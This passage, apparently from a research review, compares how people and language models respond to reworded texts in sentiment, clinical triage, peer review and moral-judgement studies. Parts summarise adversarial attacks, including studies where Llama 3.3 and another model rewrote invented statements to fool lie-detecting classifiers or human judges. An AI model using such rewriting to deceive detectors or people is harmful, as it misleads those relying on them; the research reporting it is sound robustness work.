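| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

People were worse than the software at preserving the sentiment of the reviews. Without the instruction to preserve the meaning, they changed RoBERTa's answer on 86% of the reviews. With it, they did so on 49%, and many of those edits still changed the meaning. One likely reason is that the highlighting drew their attention to the words that carry the sentiment, and replacing those was the quickest way to change RoBERTa's answer. But people needed far fewer queries than the software, not counting those used to produce the highlighting, and readers found their successful edits about as natural as the automatic ones.

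One review called a film one of "the dullest movies" the reviewer had seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and RoBERTa's prediction switched to positive. Readers gave the edited review the lowest possible sentiment rating, presumably because everything else in it was still a complaint. A worker who instead changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind" also fooled RoBERTa but not the readers.

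BAE's edits kept the sentiment 82% of the time here but only 55% of the time in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey. Text length may explain much of the difference, because a full review gives a reader plenty of other evidence of the sentiment if one word is wrong, but a short extract may not.

### Aiming at the readers instead

None of these attacks tried to mislead the people who judged the edits. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) made the comparison more even by aiming some attacks at human judges and others at classifiers. It used 243 true and 262 invented autobiographical stories, and a language model rewrote invented stories to seem true. People and classifiers both fell to chance on the rewrites aimed at them. The classifiers were right 51% of the time, and people's average ratings of true and invented stories differed by less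 than a tenth of a standard deviation. When the rewrites were aimed at the other target, the classifiers were 63% to 78% accurate, and people's ratings differed by about a third of a standard deviation.

Some of the apparent human robustness in other studies may exist only because no one chose edits to fool people. But people are already poor at spotting lies, and a weak attack is enough to reduce their accuracy to chance. Film reviews usually state the reviewer's opinion outright, which probably makes readers much harder to fool.

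Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared how well people and Llama 3.3 could fool a lie-detecting classifier. They used only statements that the classifier had labelled correctly and confidently. Each attacker had up to ten tries at rewriting a whole statement. Llama got 91% of the lies labelled as true, compared with 53% for people. People got 52% of the true statements labelled as lies, compared with 4% for Llama.

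Much of Llama's success in making lies pass as true didn't depend on being told to deceive. When the researchers asked it for a plain paraphrase without mentioning lying, 35% of the lies passed after one rewrite, compared with 54% on the first attempt when they asked it to deceive. Some of the 35% may have passed because of ordinary drift in the classifier's predictions, since it had started out unusually confident about these statements.

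Human readers in this study checked only whether each rewrite still fitted a summary of the story, so the results don't show whether the rewrites would fool a person. As in the film-review study, the human attackers strayed from the original. Pfründer and colleagues dropped almost a quarter of the human rewrites, the 70 rated lowest, but none of Llama's.

### How much of the gap survives

Most of the reported gap disappears if a valid edit has to preserve the meaning. Under the stricter limits that Morris and colleagues set, the attack fooled BERT on 5% to 15% of texts, down from 85% to 95%. The true figure for single-word substitutions is probably somewhat higher, because those limits also excluded some good synonyms.

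If the edit only has to preserve the correct label, most of the gap remains. TextFooler changed BERT's answer on 87% of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences, and readers in the larger survey labeled 86% of its edits correctly. Discarding the other 14% would still leave about 74% of the sentences with an edit that fools BERT but not a reader. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different classifiers and partly different texts. The film-review study measured both on the same reviews and gives a higher figure, 92%. For BAE on short texts, the same correction would remove nearly half of the successful edits.

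The label is the fairer standard for comparing answers, because readers and classifiers both give only a label. But an edit such as replacing "dullest" with "neatest" is an obvious change. It puts a misleading word into a text that otherwise still supports the original label, much as "Spielberg" does in "a Spielberg failure". Most of the remaining gap therefore reflects how much weight a classifier gives to one word relative to the rest of the text, and only a small part comes from edits that a reader would say leave the meaning unchanged. Both estimates are worst cases for small classifiers trained on a single task, so they don't measure how often ordinary rewording changes an answer or how language models prompted for labels would behave.

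## People and models answering the same reworded texts

Comparing people and models on the same texts, edited without consulting any model, is fairer than comparing them on texts from an adversarial attack. The most direct tests of this kind come from medicine. Readers see a description of a patient and answer yes-or-no questions about the care the patient needs.

### Opinion surveys

In an earlier study, *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested nine language models for wording effects that survey researchers had already found in people's answers to opinion questions. For example, people are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. The models generally failed to show the human pattern, especially those trained further on human feedback. But the models' answers did shift under edits such as typos,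 which don't significantly change people's answers.

People and models were sensitive to different kinds of wording changes. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so a shift in response isn't necessarily an error. The models tested are also long obsolete.

### Medical students and four models

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave 800 clinical texts to 36 medical students and four language models: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med. Three students read each text. The students and models judged whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient should come in to see a clinician, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other medical resource.

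The texts included originals and three kinds of edit:

- *Gender* edits swapped the patient's gender or removed it. The researchers left out cases where gender mattered medically, such as ovarian cancer.
- *Style* edits made the patient sound unsure, with words like "maybe" and "kind of", or more expressive, with words like "wow" and "really".
- *Format* edits turned a case description into a conversation between two copies of GPT-4, one playing the doctor and the other the patient. A further version summarised what the "patient" had said.

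The researchers report that the models reacted more than the students to gender and style, and that the students reacted more to format. But they used one measure for gender and style and another for format, and the choice of measure greatly affects the comparison.

For gender and style they used *mutual information*, which measures how much someone's answer to the original text tells you about their answer to the edited one. If $a$ is the answer to the original, $b$ is the answer to the edited version, and $P$ is how often each answer or pair of answers occurs, then

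$$\mathrm{MI}=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

The result is zero when the two answers are unrelated. The researchers treat a higher value as a sign of more stable decisions. The students scored higher than the models in nearly every comparison.

Mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are, so more stable answers can score lower. Suppose a student recommends home care for half of the patients and changes one answer in five after the edits, equally often in each direction. The student's mutual information, using natural logarithms, is 0.19. A model that recommends home care for 3% of the patients and never changes an answer scores only 0.13, and a model that never recommends it scores zero.

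This is close to what happened. The models almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended a test or other resource. The researchers used mutual information because average recommendation rates could hardly move when they were already so near 0% or 100%, but mutual information is also capped when nearly all the answers are the same. Some of the models' answers may well have changed with the patient's gender or style, but we can't tell from the low scores alone whether they did.

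For format edits, the researchers measured the share of answers that changed. Near-constant answers have the opposite effect on this measure, because a model that always answers "no" has a change rate of zero and looks perfectly robust. The two findings could therefore differ partly because the measures differ.

The students' reaction to format is better supported, because their answers moved in a consistent direction, which random disagreement among them wouldn't produce. With summaries, they recommended home care over 30% more often and medical resources about 20% less often.

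The researchers suggest two explanations for the difference between people and models. One is that the conversation and the summary may have left out symptoms, because the "patient" could only answer what the "doctor" asked, one sentence at a time. In that case, it was sensible for people to recommend less care, and the models' steadier answers would be an example of over-stability, as in tests that change the meaning on purpose. The other is that models are better than people at interpreting text written by models.

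### Physicians and five models

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, compares models with practising doctors. It measures accuracy, which avoids the problem with mutual information. Its 6,232 scenarios were built from exam questions, Reddit posts and other clinical texts. Five models answered the same three questions about every scenario. Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, answered those questions for 2,454 of the scenarios, again with three readers per text. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of the three physicians who read the original version.

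On the original texts, GPT-4o answered correctly 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because always giving the more common answer would score about 84% to 86%.

The edits were milder than those in MedPerturb. GPT-4o wrote them and was instructed to add at most one or two intensifiers or hedges per sentence. "Colourful" tone meant slightly more emphatic language, as in "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". Only the Reddit posts and a set of questions from cancer patients received tone edits, because those contain patients' own words.

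On the same two collections, colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.11 percentage points and the physicians' by about 5. The two gender edits had less effect on both, lowering accuracy by an average of 3.4 points for GPT-4o and 2.2 for the physicians. Llama-3.3-70B also lost 2.2 points, while Qwen2.5-32B lost 10.4. Because Llama lost no more than the physicians did, these figures do not show that language models in general are much more sensitive to gender than physicians are.

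An edit could also have accidentally changed something medically relevant, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for the original and edited versions. The last column below gives their average change in accuracy, in percentage points. The other two columns separate the kinds of edit by averaging the changes they report for each question.

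| Reader | Gender edits | Tone edits | All four edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.1 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.0 | −4.9 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −1.8 | −5.4 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −10.4 | −15.5 | −13.0 |

The models differed more from one another than the steadier models differed from physicians. MedGemma was the most stable of the four, but it was also the least accurate on the original texts, at 74.2%, so it had fewer correct answers to lose.

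In two of the cases behind the averages, rewording changed the recommendations of most or all of the models but not those of the physicians. One patient had stomach pain and blamed a spicy lunch. GPT-4o's edit made the patient sound less sure by changing "somewhat spicy" to "possibly spicy". The majority of physicians said that neither version called for a test. All five models agreed about the original but recommended a test after the edit. Another patient, who was being treated for cancer, reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing. The physicians wanted to see this patient and order tests whichever version they read. Four of the five models dropped both recommendations when the message said "some difficulty" and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect.

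### Which way the design leans

Restricting the analysis to stable cases favours the physicians, because it removes every case where their majority answer changed but keeps cases where a model's answer changed. Keeping only the cases where GPT-4o was stable would have made GPT-4o look steadier than the physicians. The physicians' small gains in the table probably result from this selection, since there is no obvious reason why physicians would judge patients better when the patients sound unsure.

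The analysis of all cases is biased in the opposite direction, toward overstating the edits' effect on physicians. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so none could remember an earlier answer. But this meant that on the originals, each physician's vote helped decide the answer they were scored against, and they could be wrong only if outvoted two to one. On the edited versions, physicians were scored against a vote they had taken no part in, so their accuracy would have fallen somewhat even if the edits had no effect.

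The two analyses have opposite biases, so the real gap probably lies near or between their estimates. With colourful tone, GPT-4o lost about 5 points more than the physicians on all cases and about 6 points more on the stable ones. With gender edits, the gap was 1 to 2 points. For Qwen, the gap was 11 to 16 points with colourful tone and 8 to 11 with gender edits.

Another reason to treat these estimates as rough is that the physicians and models received different instructions. The physicians saw three worked examples that explained the reasoning, including one in which a patient should both manage at home and book a visit, while the models' prompt contained only the questions. Pecher and colleagues found that vaguer prompts can make a model's answers less stable, so clearer instructions for the models might have narrowed the gap.

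The study also lacks a control version that GPT-4o reworded without changing gender or tone, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from rewriting itself. DeepSeek-R1-32B's results suggest that this omission matters. On the question of whether the patient should come in, its accuracy on stable cases fell from about 84% to 61% under each gender edit and from about 83% to 61% under each tone edit. Swapping "he" for "she" and adding "maybe" are very different changes, so when they have the same effect, the model is more likely to be unstable or reacting to something they share than to be specifically sensitive to gender.

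A model's accuracy can also stay the same when its answers change, for example if 30 correct answers become wrong and 30 wrong answers become correct. Tran (2026) gives an example in *perturber*, a paper on a tool for making controlled edits. Replacing words in a set of school science questions with words that people often confuse them with left each model's score almost unchanged but changed about fifty of its answers.

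Finally, the models are not the newest, and all except GPT-4o are fairly small open models. GPT-4o also wrote the edits it was later tested on, which could have helped or hurt its results.

### How often people disagree anyway

The physicians' majority answer changed between the original and the edited version in roughly 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the edit. The second analysis discarded these cases. The rate reached 23% for gender edits, which seems very high for doctors reading about the same symptoms in a man or a woman.

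Most of those changes probably have little to do with the edits. Different physicians read the two versions, and two panels of three would sometimes reach different verdicts even on an identical text. A good human baseline would measure this disagreement by giving the same unedited text to two panels. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the 9% to 27% comes from the wording.

The agreement figures in *Sense and Sensitivity* are inconsistent with its accuracy figures, so they don't settle the matter. When three physicians split two to one on a yes-or-no question, the minority answer counts as an error and two of the three pairs of physicians disagree, so the rate of disagreement between pairs should be twice the error rate. Physicians made errors on 9.5% of the original questions, which implies that pairs disagreed about 19% of the time. The reported agreement is 92.7%, which would mean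 only about 7% disagreement if it refers to pairs. If it instead means that all three physicians agreed, the accuracy figure implies agreement of about 71%, which is no closer. The high rate of changed verdicts fits the lower level of agreement implied by the accuracy figures better.

The medical students in *MedPerturb* agreed even less. Their Fleiss' kappa was between 0.2 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 means people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. Agreement was lowest on the machine-written summaries.

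A human baseline for borderline cases depends partly on who happens to read them, whereas a model with fixed settings usually gives the same answer to the same text. Comparing one doctor's answer to version A with another doctor's answer to version B will therefore overestimate how sensitive doctors are to wording. Comparing averages or majority votes reduces this problem but hides the inconsistency that a patient who sees only one doctor would face.

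Disagreement is also a reason to be careful about calling a model's answer an error. If three physicians split two to one over whether a patient can stay at home, the minority answer is defensible, but a model that gives it is marked wrong. If a rewording changes the model's answer in such a close case, the model looks brittle. Changes in the model's answer are most worrying when the physicians unanimously gave the same answer to both versions. Reporting those changes separately would be more informative than an average over all stable cases, which include split votes.

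### Paraphrases without a human comparison

Tests of newer models cover more kinds of text but mostly don't include people. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased factual and mathematical questions and gave every version to 13 models, the strongest of which were GPT-4.1 and versions of Qwen 3. The task was question answering, not classification, but the researchers reduced each free-form answer to one of a few labels or a final number. They turned off random sampling so that any change in the answers would come from the wording.

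Average accuracy usually changed by 5 points or less, but individual answers were less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings. For up to 47%, at least two wordings led to different results.

Some of this instability is less serious than it sounds, because the second figure grows with the number of paraphrases, just as an attack's success rate grows with the number of edits tried. The figure would also grow for people.

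The first figure partly reflects how the researchers labelled answers to factual questions, which could be correct, incorrect or "not attempted". GPT-3.5's result changed on 21.8% of the questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. It answered 9.1% correctly in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote across the wordings. Even if these two groups of questions didn't overlap, changes to or from a correct answer could account for at most 15.9 of the 21.8 points. The rest must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer, which matter less to a user who wanted the correct answer.

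Faulty paraphrases may explain another part. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed those that seemed to change the meaning. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92% to 98% asked exactly the same thing, depending on the dataset. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, average accuracy across the wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than on the originals for all 13 models. The loss was 4.3 points for GPT-4.1, which solved 94.0% of the originals, and 4.4 points for the smallest Qwen model, which solved 62.7%. A few paraphrases with a missing or altered number would produce a similar loss in every model. A similar loss would also occur if the models' training data had included the problems in their original wording.

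People checked the paraphrases but didn't answer the questions, so we can't say whether 23% is much worse than people would do. Most adults would presumably be very consistent on clearly stated arithmetic, but they would often be guessing on obscure facts, and guesses can change with the wording or for no reason.

Tran found that edits meant to preserve meaning don't always do so, even when they are made by a tool built for the purpose. A language model rated the original and edited texts as having the same meaning for all the layout changes, but for only 74% of the changes to individual words, such as typos and synonyms. The model may be wrongly counting some typos as changes in meaning.

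### Typos and learners' English

A more recent model still loses accuracy to typos, but only when there are many. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, added typing errors to standard tests at three levels of severity. They also rewrote the questions in the style of beginning English learners with eight different first languages. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

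| Version of the question | ChatGPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.7% | 83.6% | 69.2% |
| Light typos | 84.9% | 81.6% | 68.6% |
| Heavy typos | 80.8% | 77.3% | 62.6% |
| Beginner's English (Arabic speaker) | 68.8% | 65.9% | 55.3% |
| Beginner's English and heavy typos | 64.1% | 61.9% | 49.5% |

Light typos lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score by less than one point, and heavy typos lowered it by about five. Beginner's English lowered it by between 12 points, when the text imitated a native French speaker, and 17 points, when it imitated a native Arabic speaker.

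The drop in accuracy for beginner's English is hard to interpret as over-sensitivity, because a beginner's vocabulary lacks many of the terms in a law or physics question, and replacing a precise term with a vague one can remove information needed to answer. A human expert might also lose accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe the rewrites as preserving meaning, but they tested only models, so there are no human scores to check that claim against.

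Heavy typos lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score from 78.4% to 52.9% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact formatting instructions. A program marks the answers, and if a typo damages a word that the answer must contain, the program accepts either the damaged word or the corrected one, but not both. A person would also have to guess which one was wanted, so this test can't distinguish a failure to understand from an ambiguous instruction.

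### Confident writing in machine peer review

Tone affects recent models outside medicine too. Scientific conferences have started to use language models to help with peer review. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in more confident language and again in more hesitant language. Six models then reviewed the versions separately and scored them from 1 to 10. The researchers treated a score above 4.5 as acceptance.

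| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |

All six models gave higher average scores to the confident versions. GPT-5.5 gave them 3.6, against 3.5 for the other versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 4.6, against 4.2. Claude's scores were close to the threshold, so the 0.4-point difference changed many decisions.

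Much of Gemini's instability was unrelated to tone. When it reviewed an identical paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and Claude. Its changed decisions, like the physicians' changed verdicts, need to be compared with how often they would change if the text stayed the same.

The hesitant versions departed much further from normal writing than the confident ones did. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hesitant versions 13.6. All six models scored the hesitant versions significantly below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. Heavy hedging therefore lowered scores more than confidence raised them.

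A reviewer could have a good reason for that penalty. In one example, a method that works "while preserving" a paper's content became one that works "while seeking to preserve" it. The second wording is a weaker claim, and a careful human reader might ask whether the method succeeded. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found high similarity between the versions on several automatic measures, but the hedged versions scored lowest on the measure designed to check factual consistency. The evidence and results in the papers were supposed to stay the same, so a change in the verdict is still a concern, though it is less clearly a mistake than reacting to a patient's gender.

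Nobody gave these versions to human reviewers, but there is some evidence about how people respond to a related difference, between native and non-native English. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020), which found preliminary signs that reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. The six models showed no significant preference of this kind. When told to give weight to style, GPT-5.5 favoured the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the other, so it could detect the difference but mostly didn't act on it unprompted.

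People may be more easily influenced than the models on this point. The comparison is tentative because the two studies used different texts, and the non-native versions given to the models contained no grammatical mistakes, which may have made them less likely to affect the models' judgments. Giving human reviewers the confident, hesitant, native and non-native versions of the 504 papers would allow a direct comparison, but it would take at least two thousand reviews.

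## Edits that change or destroy the meaning

Researchers test for over-stability with edits that make the old answer wrong or leave no right answer. Many of the best-known results come from models that are now obsolete, but several of these studies also gave edited texts to people.

### Scrambled sentences

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) designed nine edits to strip a text of its meaning. Some only reorder the words, for example by shuffling or alphabetizing them. Others delete or replace the half of the words that matter least to a model's output. For each edit, crowd workers judged 80% to 100% of the resulting texts meaningless, compared with 8% of ordinary sentences.

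In one NLI example, shuffling the words turned the hypothesis "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" into "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". RoBERTa labelled it as entailed with a probability of 99% before the edit and 97% after. Across MNLI, RoBERTa kept its answer for 79% of the shuffled hypotheses. Averaged over all nine edits, it gave its chosen label a probability of 95%, slightly below the 98% for ordinary text. Crowd workers correctly labelled 77% of the unedited NLI examples but only 35% of 450 edited ones, which is about what guessing achieves with three labels.

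The 79% is how often RoBERTa kept its original answer after shuffling, and the 35% is how often people chose the correct label, so the two are not directly comparable. But RoBERTa labelled 87% of the unedited examples correctly and changed its answer on 21% of the shuffled ones, so it was still right on at least 66% of those. That is well above the people's 35%, although their score also covers edits that do more damage than shuffling.

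Gupta and colleagues argue that these edits erase every sign of the correct label, so a reliable model should be unsure and choose at random, but one of their own experiments suggests otherwise. RoBERTa trained only on shuffled film-review sentences classified 92% of ordinary ones correctly, compared with 94% after normal training, and it also lost little on MNLI. It could not have learned the task this way unless the shuffled texts still carried information about the label. This is hardly surprising for sentiment, since a person can also guess the verdict from words like "awful" and "dull" in any order. People can also understand some other kinds of scrambled text, such as words whose letters are out of order (*Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, 2025). Keeping the original label was therefore often a reasonable guess, but giving it a probability of 95% is harder to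 justify.

Part of the problem was that RoBERTa had no way to reject a text. When Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" label and trained the model to use it, the model caught 97% of the meaningless MNLI inputs, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by about two percentage points.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, scrambled both sentences of each NLI pair 100 times, never leaving a word in its original position. For 98.7% of the MNLI examples, RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one of the 100 versions. A program that picked labels at random would almost always hit the correct one at least once in 100 tries, so we can conclude little from this result.

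RoBERTa gave the same label to 71% of the scrambled versions of examples it had labelled correctly in their normal order. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, would score 100%, so RoBERTa made some use of order. It was also confident about many of its answers, so it wasn't just guessing.

Two NLI experts labelled 200 of the scrambled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. RoBERTa got all 200 right, but only because Sinha and colleagues had chosen pairs that it labelled correctly. Half came from examples that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in their normal order, and half from examples that it had got wrong. It labelled about 38% of the scrambled versions of the second kind correctly. On randomly chosen scrambles from the same mix, it would have scored about 55%, close to the better expert. The selected scrambles may have been easier than average for people too, but the human disadvantage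 is much smaller than a comparison with 100% suggests.

Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to make low-confidence predictions on scrambled text, without reducing its accuracy on normal text. The share of examples with at least one correctly labelled scramble fell from 98% to 33%. A model that gave every scrambled text the same label would score about a third, so RoBERTa had probably learned to recognise scrambled text and treat it all alike.

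### Deleting words one at a time

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, shortened texts instead of scrambling them. Their procedure, *input reduction*, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full text $x$ and note the label $y$ that it chooses.
2. Score each word $x_i$ by how much the probability of that label falls without it, $g(x_i)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$, where $f$ is the model's probability and $x_{-i}$ is the text with the word removed.
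3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
4. If the model still chooses $y$, go back to step 2 with the shorter text. If not, restore the last word and stop.

In practice, they estimated the scores with a faster method and tried several low-scoring words at each step to find the shortest possible text.

One SNLI example paired the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" with the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street", and the model labelled the pair a contradiction. When the procedure cut the hypothesis to the single word "dancing", the model still predicted contradiction, though its probability fell from 98% to 71%. A reader who had to label "dancing" would more naturally pick entailment. The procedure cut SNLI hypotheses to 1.5 words on average.

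In one question-answering example, the question lost its meaning as soon as the first word was removed. The passage said where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Without the word "Broncos", nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the system kept giving the Broncos' location with about 90% confidence, even when the question was cut to "Where did practice Super?"

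For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. They gave the original texts to one group of crowd workers and the reduced texts to another. The passage row gives F1 scores, and the other rows give accuracy.

| Task | People, original text | People, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| NLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| NLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| NLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
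| Questions about a passage | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| Questions about an image | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The models were right on every reduced text, because the procedure stops before the answer changes. On NLI, people averaged 47% accuracy across the three labels, whereas always choosing the same label would average 33%. The reduced NLI texts therefore contained some useful information, so the researchers' conclusion that reduced texts don't contain enough to support any label is too strong for that task. Still, the reduced texts looked nearly arbitrary to people. On most of the tasks, they had little or no preference between a reduced text and one with the same number of words deleted at random.

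Input reduction also favours the model, because it deletes words that the model can do without. A search for words that people don't need would have kept "Broncos". Input reduction shows that a model can remain confident after the decisive word is removed, which also matters for explanations that rank words by this kind of score. It doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary incomplete text.

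### Small edits that change the correct answer

People can disagree about what a model should do with a scrambled text or a one-word hypothesis. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) avoids that problem by using edits that produce a normal text with a clear answer, usually different from the original one. Researchers who knew a dataset well wrote the edits by hand, without choosing them for their effect on a model. The method resembles counterfactually augmented data, but the edited examples are used for testing instead of training.

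One task is to decide whether an argument supports a claim. The argument that school uniforms emphasise social divisions counts against the claim that they should be worn. Changing "worn" to "banned" makes the same argument support the claim.

A *contrast set* consists of an original example and its edited versions, and a model is *consistent* on the set only if it gets all of them right. The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested themselves on four, and nobody answered questions about their own edits. The last two rows use stricter or partial-credit scoring because the tasks require written answers.

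| Dataset | Model, original → edited | Model consistency | People, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.8% → 84.2% | 77.8% | 94.3% → 93.9% |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments about claims) | 90.3% → 85.7% | 78.8% | 91.5% → 90.3% |
| Quoref (who or what a passage refers to) | 70.5% → 55.4% | 29.9% | 95.2% → 88.4% |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7% → 32.5% | 17.6% | 76.0% → 73.0% |

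Gardner and colleagues don't report consistency for people, but the accuracy figures give a lower limit. On film reviews, people got 5.7% of the originals and 6.1% of the edited versions wrong. Even if every mistake fell on a different pair, people were consistent on 88% of the pairs, compared with 78% for BERT. On arguments about claims, the lower limit for people is 82% and RoBERTa reached 79%, so the gap could be as small as three points.

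When BERT misjudged a pair of film reviews, it nearly always gave both versions the same label, even though every edit had reversed the correct label. It got about 6% of the originals and 16% of the edited reviews wrong, and at least one version wrong in 22% of the pairs, so it almost never got both wrong. Getting exactly one right means giving both the same label, which BERT did on roughly one review in five. By the same reasoning, people did so on at most 12%. The estimate for BERT holds only if its accuracy on the reviews chosen for editing matched its accuracy on the test set as a whole.

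### Moral judgements

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made similar edits to 30 short descriptions of behaviour. They changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, so that the sentence looked much the same but described a very different act. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both versions.

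The table shows average ratings for people and for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that the paper often calls "GPT-4".

| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" → "to shave him" | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Found a briefcase and tried to locate its "owner" → "key" | +3.36 → −0.47 | +3.64 → +3.74 |
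| Closed the lift door on an elderly "neighbor" → "mosquito" | −2.36 → +1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Set traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The first edit turns a humiliation into a service, and the second turns a campaign against injustice into a campaign to free guilty people. In the third, someone who was trying to return a briefcase now seems to want to open it. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed in any of these cases, though they did change when cats became rats.

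Across all 30 items, rewording changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The change was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. Testing only the original items would not have revealed this gap between models and people, because every model's ratings on those items correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded items, the correlations were between 0.46 and 0.64.

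Some of the 2.20 points may reflect people's puzzlement. They disagreed more about most of the reworded items, several of which are absurd, and a divided group's average tends towards the middle of the scale. That tendency can't explain the result for the item about prisoners, whose average rating changed from clearly positive to clearly negative. The instructions also told both people and models that surprising words were not errors, so there was no good reason to read "shave" as "shame".

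This result is the opposite of the medical ones, in which GPT-4o's recommendations lost more accuracy than the physicians' did when patients sounded slightly more emphatic. Here, people's ratings moved about five times as far as GPT-4o-mini's when a new word reversed the moral point of a sentence. The tasks and models differ, so the numbers can't be combined, but people clearly aren't always more stable than models. People and models react to different changes, so a test that uses only one kind of edit will make one of them look more sensitive than it is.

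### The same words in different roles

Many of the reworded moral items contain a new word that a model could have detected. An edit is harder to detect when it keeps the main words and changes who does what to whom. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) used such edits in *When word order matters*, a brain-imaging study in the journal eLife, revised in May 2026. They scanned 30 people reading 108 sentences, divided into six groups. The sentences within each group shared many words. One group started from "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". In a swapped version, the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

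For each pair of sentences within a group, the researchers measured how similar the readers' brain activity was. They also measured the similarity of the vectors (lists of numbers) that various computer models use to represent the sentences. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities. Another 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

| How the similarity of two sentences was calculated | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
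|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Language-model vectors, average of five models | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors grouped by role (who acted, on what) | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | not measured | 0.838 |

Swapped sentences were more alike in the language-model vectors than in people's judgements. Fodor and colleagues conclude that these models do not combine words and structure into a sentence meaning the way the brain does. The brain data are weak support for this, because even the best method's correlation with brain activity was only 0.070, and people's own similarity ratings had almost no correlation with it. If human judgements of meaning don't match the brain measure, a model's failure to match it is hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that the ratings and brain activity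 didn't match because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time.

The ratings are better evidence, and by that measure GPT-4 did best when the researchers asked it directly how similar two sentences were. This shows that similar vectors are a poor guide to what a language model can distinguish when asked. A classifier built on sentence vectors might therefore confuse swapped sentences that a prompted model would tell apart. The vectors came from other models, including one of OpenAI's, so the result doesn't compare GPT-4's answers with its own internal state. The role-based method also relied on GPT-4 to work out who did what.

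### Newer models

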